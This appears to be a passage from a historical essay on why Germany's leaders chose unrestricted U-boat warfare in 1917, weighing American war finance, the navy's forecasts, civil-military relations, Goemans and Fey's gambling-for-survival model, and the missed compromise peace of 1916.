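American money arrived fastest. *War borrowing*, an account of American wartime finance, records that the Treasury advanced $200 million to Britain immediately after Congress passed the loan act on 24 April. France and Italy received $125 million ten days later. Walter Hines Page, the American ambassador in London, forwarded British figures in *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Page) to the Secretary of State* (1917). They show that American government loans of $685 million covered about 60 per cent of what the British government paid out in New York between 1 April and 14 July.

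Holtzendorff had dismissed the importance of American money, but by the winter of 1916–17 Britain was running short of the dollars it needed to buy the goods its ships carried.

### If Germany had waited

Britain was buying American supplies for itself and, increasingly, for its allies. It paid by shipping gold, selling American securities and borrowing in New York. In October 1916 the chancellor of the exchequer, Reginald McKenna, warned the cabinet that by the following June the American president would be able "to dictate his own terms to us", according to a memorandum quoted by Mental Floss.

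The pressure soon increased. Martin Horn's *War Finance Great Britain and Ireland*, in 1914-1918-Online, describes how, late in 1916, the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, blocked a British plan to borrow through short-term Treasury bills. Wilson had requested this, hoping a shortage of money would make the Allies accept his mediation. By the spring of 1917, Britain's overdraft with J.P. Morgan, its New York bankers, had reached nearly $400 million.

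Germany began its campaign when the United States was using Allied debts to push for peace talks. In *US Ambassador Page to President Woodrow Wilson, March 5 1917*, Page told the president that a large credit was the greatest help America could give the Allies, but that the government could not grant it directly without going to war with Germany. The U-boat campaign brought the United States into the war a month later, which removed that obstacle.

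Russia was also close to collapse. The tsar lost his throne on 15 March, six weeks after the campaign began, and the Bolsheviks took power in November and made peace with Germany. Douglas Peifer argues that the U-boats brought America into the war just as revolution and war weariness threatened the Allies' ability to fight. If Germany had kept America neutral, it might have faced an exhausted Britain and France in 1918 with no American army coming to help them. Germany could also have continued a limited submarine campaign, which Holtzendorff himself estimated would sink 400,000 tons of shipping a month.

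One weakness of the case for waiting is that it relies on hindsight. The German leaders could not have known in January how soon Russia would collapse. This makes their decision easier to excuse, but does not show that it was better than waiting.

The financial crisis might also have been less decisive than it looks. Horn thinks Britain could perhaps have kept paying for its own war, but could not have supported its allies for long. The British Treasury went further in the memorandum that Page forwarded in July, declaring Britain's means of paying in America "exhausted" and warning that the alliance's finances would collapse within days without more help. But the officials who wrote it were asking for money and had good reason to stress the danger. Britain still had about £140 million in gold, though the Treasury said that giving up more than a very small part of it would destroy confidence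 in Britain's credit.

Wilson was seeking a compromise peace and did not want to use this power to give Germany a victory. The History News Network reports that the historian Philip Zelikow thinks Wilson missed a real chance of such a peace in late 1916. German leaders who wanted to keep control of Belgium might not have seen it as a gain. A limited campaign could also have killed more Americans and brought the United States into the war later. Berlin already suspected that American loans to the Allies would eventually bring it in.

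Waiting would also have prolonged the hunger at home. Broadberry and Vonyó attribute at most about a quarter of the fall in German food consumption to the British blockade. Most of the rest came from a collapse in farm output, because Germany had mobilised too much of its economy for war. But Germany held out longer than Holtzendorff had feared, fighting on until November 1918, more than a year past his deadline, even with the United States on the other side.

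## How historians explain the decision

In *Germany's 'last card'*, Matthew Stibbe (2009) lists earlier historians' explanations of why German leaders took a risk that several of them had clearly described. Some historians thought the politicians had surrendered to the military, while others saw a desperate gamble driven by war aims. Others saw revenge for the British blockade, or an attempt to lift morale in the "turnip winter" of 1916–17. Most of these motives could have operated together, but the explanations imply different kinds of failure. Only one of these kinds appears in Harari's military examples, where commanders pursue a military goal at the expense of the political goal it was meant to serve.

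### Soldiers and politicians

Gerhard Ritter, a German historian of militarism, called his 1964 volume on Bethmann's wartime chancellorship *The Tragedy of Statecraft*. The view that soldiers and sailors overrode the statesmen is still common. Lieutenant Colonel Markus Meyer of the German armed forces wrote in War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, that generals and admirals repeatedly made the politicians accept supposed military necessities, first the invasion of Belgium and later the U-boat campaign. He quoted a note the Kaiser wrote on a newspaper article in late 1915, to the effect that politics should stay silent in wartime until strategy let it speak again.

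German institutions made this easier. According to an essay on strategy in The American Interest, few soldiers anywhere before 1914 accepted that policy should shape how they fought. But Britain and France had set up committees in which ministers and commanders had to argue out their differences, and in December 1916 Lloyd George formed a small war cabinet for the same purpose. In Germany, only the Kaiser had authority over both the civilian government and the military. Even before the war, the General Staff did not properly inform the civilian government of its plans, according to 1914-1918-online's *Civilian and Military Power (Germany)* (2020). No civilian in Berlin had the kind of power over Holtzendorff that let Lloyd George push a reluctant Admiralty into trying convoys in April 1917.

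Isabel Hull argues in *Absolute Destruction* (2013) that the German army's routines, with no effective civilian institutions to check them, led it to seek the complete destruction of Germany's enemies as the only guarantee of security. Erich von Falkenhayn, Hindenburg's predecessor, had reluctantly accepted political, legal and economic limits on the war. Hull describes how Hindenburg and Ludendorff overrode those limits once civilian government had virtually collapsed. She groups the U-boat campaign with the deportation of Belgian workers and the destruction of northern France in 1917.

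The 1920 parliamentary inquiry, in Gay's collection, found that officers had also influenced what other people knew. Major Franz von Papen, the military attaché in the United States, had warned Falkenhayn that Germany would lose the war unless it kept America out. The head of the Supreme Command's information department stopped Papen from correcting mistaken estimates of American resources in the press. When the Reichstag left the U-boat question to the Supreme Command in October 1916, its members had not seen the government's reports on American strength and did not know that the government had been encouraging Wilson to mediate.

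The inquiry noted that the civilian leaders offered no opposition when the decision was made, and it blamed them for allowing something they believed would harm the country. Its dissenting member replied that they had never thought the campaign hopeless. He had a point, at least about Bethmann, who by Herwig's account called its chances "downright favorable" at Pless. This suggests that Bethmann half believed the admirals, rather than giving way against his better judgment.

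In his memoirs, Helfferich used Clausewitz to give a civilian's version of the explanation. He wrote that a head of state has to direct diplomacy and fighting toward the same goal, and sometimes has to scale back that goal to fit the means. He thought diplomacy and fighting came into conflict over the U-boat question. If he was right, Germany's commanders failed in the way Harari describes, because they pursued the narrow goal of defeating Britain even though it conflicted with the wider goal of ending the war on terms Germany could accept.

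### The experts and the navy

Herwig gives more weight to the navy's experts, whose tables framed the debate. Their forecast assumed that Britain's economy, like any modern economy, was a precision machine that would go on breaking down once disturbed. Herwig contrasts this with the view of the economic historian Avner Offer, who calls a modern economy "a self-repairing mechanism, not a machine". The way Britain kept its mines supplied with pit props fits Offer's view better.

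Offer blames the officers as well as the economics. Nathan Greenwood (2021), in *A Strategic Analysis of Germany's 1917 Unrestricted Submarine Warfare Campaign*, a paper written at the US Naval War College, quotes Offer's criticism of their "intuitive reasoning" and excessive confidence in their own judgement. Herwig reports that Captain Magnus von Levetzow came across a story by Arthur Conan Doyle in which eight submarines starve Britain into defeat in six weeks, and passed it on to the fleet commander and the Kaiser. He also reports that Rear Admiral Karl Hollweg concluded during a memorial service in 1916 that God wanted Germany to wage unrestricted submarine warfare. Officers like these hardly needed 37 pages of statistics to convince them, so the tables may have done more to persuade outsiders than to inform the navy.

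Some assumptions were not supported by any tables. The historian Lawrence Sondhaus points out that German leaders took for granted that U-boats could stop an American army from reaching France, according to the description of his book in Historic Naval Fiction's *Modern Era Naval Non-Fiction Section*. The inquiry also found that the leaders held this belief and had therefore hardly considered what American troops might do in Europe, although Helfferich had given them good reason to doubt the belief.

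The navy was also concerned about its own future. Herwig writes that the battle fleet had been idle for most of the war, so the service's survival depended on action at sea, which only the U-boats could provide. The Battle of Jutland in 1916 had made this clear. Greenwood notes that Britain could have sent 24 capital ships back to sea immediately afterwards, while Germany had only ten left. The German fleet commander, Admiral Reinhard Scheer, concluded that even the most successful fleet battle would not force Britain to make peace.

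If the navy wanted to justify itself, it is odd that its leaders put so little into building U-boats. In the spring of 1917, with the campaign at its height, Admiral Eduard von Capelle of the Navy Office was thinking about "a special cemetery for our existing submarines" after the war. In October he worried that unlimited orders for new ones would threaten officers' promotions and the symmetry of the battle fleet. The navy may still have wanted to justify itself, but his remarks suggest that some admirals wanted the U-boats to save the reputation of a service they still thought of as a fleet of big ships.

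A larger difficulty is that some of the men who made the decision did not believe the navy's figures. In a remark quoted by the political scientists Goemans and Fey (2008) in *Risky but Rational*, Ludendorff said in early 1917 that he did not expect the U-boats to bring England to its knees, whatever the navy promised. He only hoped that a shortage of ships would make England ready for "a sensible peace". Herwig himself lists other reasons people supported the campaign, including revenge for the blockade and dread of another winter of war.

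Where the figures did persuade people, those people had the right goal but relied on a mistaken forecast, which better economists might have prevented. But if the navy promised victory to save itself, better economists would not have helped, because its leaders had their own interests.

### A gamble by men who expected to lose

Ludendorff wanted the campaign despite his doubts because he thought Germany would lose a long war. He later wrote that if the war went on, "our defeat seemed inevitable". Baron Flotow, an Austrian diplomat, reported to Vienna that the Germans argued that time was on the enemy's side, and that Germany and its allies could not fight on after 1917 with any prospect of success.

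Goemans and Fey collected these statements, along with evidence that German leaders knew how much they were risking. Bethmann had called the campaign a *Vabanquespiel*, a bet of everything on one throw. Ludendorff expected that America, once in the war, would arm itself as thoroughly as Britain had. When Bethmann asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, they answered by asking where Germany would be by autumn if it had not used its U-boats and had to beg for peace out of exhaustion. Goemans and Fey take this reply as a sign that the navy knew its proposal was a last-gasp gamble.

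Sondhaus reads the decision similarly. According to Publishers Weekly's summary of his *German Submarine Warfare in World War I* (2017), by 1916 the government saw no alternative to the campaign, whatever the risk of American intervention.

Greenwood argues that unrestricted submarine warfare was the best military option the Germans had, given what they knew. The land war was deadlocked and the battle fleet was too weak to break the blockade. After the earlier U-boat campaigns, the British merchant fleet was still 94 per cent of its original size. Even twice as many boats would have needed at least two years to win under the existing restrictions. Surfacing to give a warning also exposed a U-boat to armed merchant ships and to Q-ships, which were warships disguised as harmless traders. But U-boats were very hard to catch. In one week of September 1916, three of them sank 30 ships off the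 British coast while 572 patrol vessels searched for them, and all three escaped.

Greenwood also defends the timing. Ludendorff thought America could not put a major army into Europe until 1919, and the Americans assumed the same. Greenwood therefore blames the defeat on German diplomacy. He thinks Germany should have allied with Japan, whose navy could have kept American warships in the Pacific. But Japan had been at war with Germany since August 1914 and had seized German territory in China and the Pacific, so it had little to gain by changing sides.

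A deeper problem with Greenwood's division of the blame is that the American response was part of the military calculation, since the plan could work only if Britain gave in before American help arrived. He concedes that even while sinkings matched the forecast, the campaign was not on course to win in the time promised. Calling the strategy sound and the diplomacy faulty repeats the separation of war from policy that Meyer thinks ruined Germany.

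Holger Afflerbach's *On a Knife Edge* (2022) is more critical of the men who made the decision. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, he finds that both the army and the navy regularly overestimated their chances, and that German policy was often incoherent. He also thinks Germany might have obtained a tolerable compromise peace if it had kept the United States neutral. His chapter *The Misjudged Stand-off* (2022) treats the German peace offer, Wilson's initiative and the U-boat decision as linked events. On this view, the leaders were too pessimistic about waiting as well as too optimistic about the U-boats.

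Germany's leaders could have known they were gambling and still misjudged the odds. To the extent that they judged the odds fairly, they knowingly gambled for the right goal, and their defeat does not show that they had lost sight of what the war was for. But this explanation becomes another one about bad forecasts to the extent that Afflerbach is right.

### Leaders with their own positions to lose

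Goemans and Fey think the leaders were gambling for themselves as well as for Germany. They argue that a moderate peace would have been nearly as dangerous to Germany's rulers as defeat, and they use a mathematical model to show why this would make a gamble attractive.

In the model, the outcome of a war, x, runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A leader cares only about staying in power, which requires the support of more than half of a group of n people. Each member supports him with probability s(x), which rises as the outcome improves. His chance of survival is then roughly Φ[√n(s(x) − ½)], where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the area under the bell curve up to a given point. Plotted against the outcome, this chance forms an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends and steep around the point where half the group supports him.

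Suppose there are 200 people in the group and each person's probability of support is x. A leader heading for an outcome of 0.4 has about an 8 per cent chance of survival. If he takes a bet with even odds of 0.2 or 0.6, the average outcome for his country is still 0.4, but his chance of survival rises to about 46 per cent. A worse defeat would hardly reduce his chance, because he would probably have lost power anyway. But a leader heading for 0.6 already has a 92 per cent chance, and an even bet on 0.4 or 0.8 would cut it to about 54 per cent.

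Britain could in principle have prevented Germany's gamble by offering better peace terms. In the model, a country makes such an offer only if the other side's leaders need relatively little to stay in power. Otherwise it does better to let them gamble. Goemans and Fey think Britain let Germany gamble for this reason. On 19 December 1916 Lloyd George demanded "complete restitution, full reparation, effectual guarantees", terms that British leaders knew Germany would not accept.

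The historical case rests on German domestic politics. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Analyzing Germany's Downfall* (2018) describes how the elections of 1912 produced the first centre-left majority in the Reichstag. The following year, that majority passed a vote of no confidence in Bethmann after he supported the army in a dispute over an officer who had beaten a civilian. The vote could not remove him, but it alarmed the ruling classes. Goemans and Fey argue that the landowners, industrialists and officers behind the regime would not share power with the workers, so they had to reward the workers for the war in some other way. In September 1914 Bethmann noted with approval the Kaiser's idea of giving deserving soldiers land annexed from Belgium and France. German leaders also wanted the enemy to pay for the war, because they feared that higher taxes would cause unrest. Britain's rulers could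 reward their people with the vote, and in 1918 they more than doubled the number of voters.

The evidence about motives is less conclusive. Zimmermann, the foreign secretary, said in early January 1917 that he would be the first to reject the U-boat campaign if someone showed him "a way to obtain a reasonable peace". He might have said this out of concern for the Prussian aristocracy or for Germany. The model also assumes that a gamble leaves the average outcome unchanged, but Holtzendorff presented the campaign as by far the best hope of winning.

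The individual leaders don't fit the theory very well either. Bethmann's position was the weakest, yet he was the most reluctant to gamble. Hindenburg and Ludendorff, who pressed hardest for the campaign, were popular heroes at the time. Goemans and Fey could answer that they are describing a ruling class, not the careers of a few men. But this makes the theory harder to test, and they say they set out only to show the mechanism at work in a single case.

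If this explanation is right, decision-makers with interests of their own took a risk on behalf of people who would suffer most of the harm. They would have been pursuing an aim of their own, for which the risk made sense, rather than mistaking a military target for the national interest.

### War aims and the missed peace

Restraint at sea could have been worthwhile only if Germany's leaders were willing to accept the kind of peace it might bring. In his 1961 study of German war aims, the historian Fritz Fischer gave strong reasons to doubt that they were. Goemans and Fey report that he documented, among other plans, one to annex a strip of Poland and settle it with Germans whom the government considered politically reliable.

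The documents in Gay's collection show how far apart Germany's leaders were in the days before Pless. On 2 January 1917 the Kaiser said that there could be no more concessions to Belgium, that its king must not return and that Germany must control the Flemish coast. Two days later, Bethmann drafted but did not send a telegram allowing the ambassador in Washington to tell Wilson the main German terms in confidence. Instead, on 7 January, Zimmermann told the ambassador to play for time, after the Supreme Command had struck out a pledge about restoring Belgium. Yet Goemans and Fey find that at the end of 1916 Germany was willing to restore Belgium on conditions and had dropped its demand to protect the Flemish coast. Germany's stated aims that winter varied with the week and the office.

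The historian Philip Zelikow's *The Road Less Traveled* (2021) centres on the missed peace, which he does not think German ambitions made impossible. In a podcast reported by The Washington Times (2021), he said the Germans "only adopted the U-boat war because their peace move had failed". According to a review in the Dutch military journal Militaire Spectator (2023), Bethmann asked his ambassador as early as 2 September 1916 whether Wilson could mediate if Germany guaranteed Belgium's conditional restoration. Another review, in Position Papers, describes a group in the British government around H. H. Asquith, then prime minister, that would have accepted peace if Germany restored and compensated Belgium.

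Zelikow blames much of the failure on Wilson. *What if World War I had ended without US intervention?* (Charlie Stevenson, 2021) summarises his view that the president wanted a peace conference but did not know how to bring one about. This would make American actions, as well as German ones, part of the explanation.

Most historians reject the idea that a negotiated peace was possible in December 1916, according to the University of Virginia's Miller Center. By then Lloyd George had replaced Asquith and was demanding terms that Germany would not accept. A reviewer for the History News Network writes that Zelikow does not settle whether Bethmann could have persuaded the Kaiser, Hindenburg and Ludendorff to make the necessary concessions. The deleted pledge on Belgium suggests that he could not. But the Allied position also weakens the argument that German war aims prevented peace, since the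 Allies might have refused to negotiate even if Germany had demanded less.

The inquiry's majority thought an opening had existed and that Germany failed to use it partly because it lacked "a definite political object" that matched its strength. Germany's leaders did not agree on an ultimate goal. Bethmann wanted a settlement he could negotiate, the generals wanted territory, and the Kaiser's demands grew when the Allies refused to talk.
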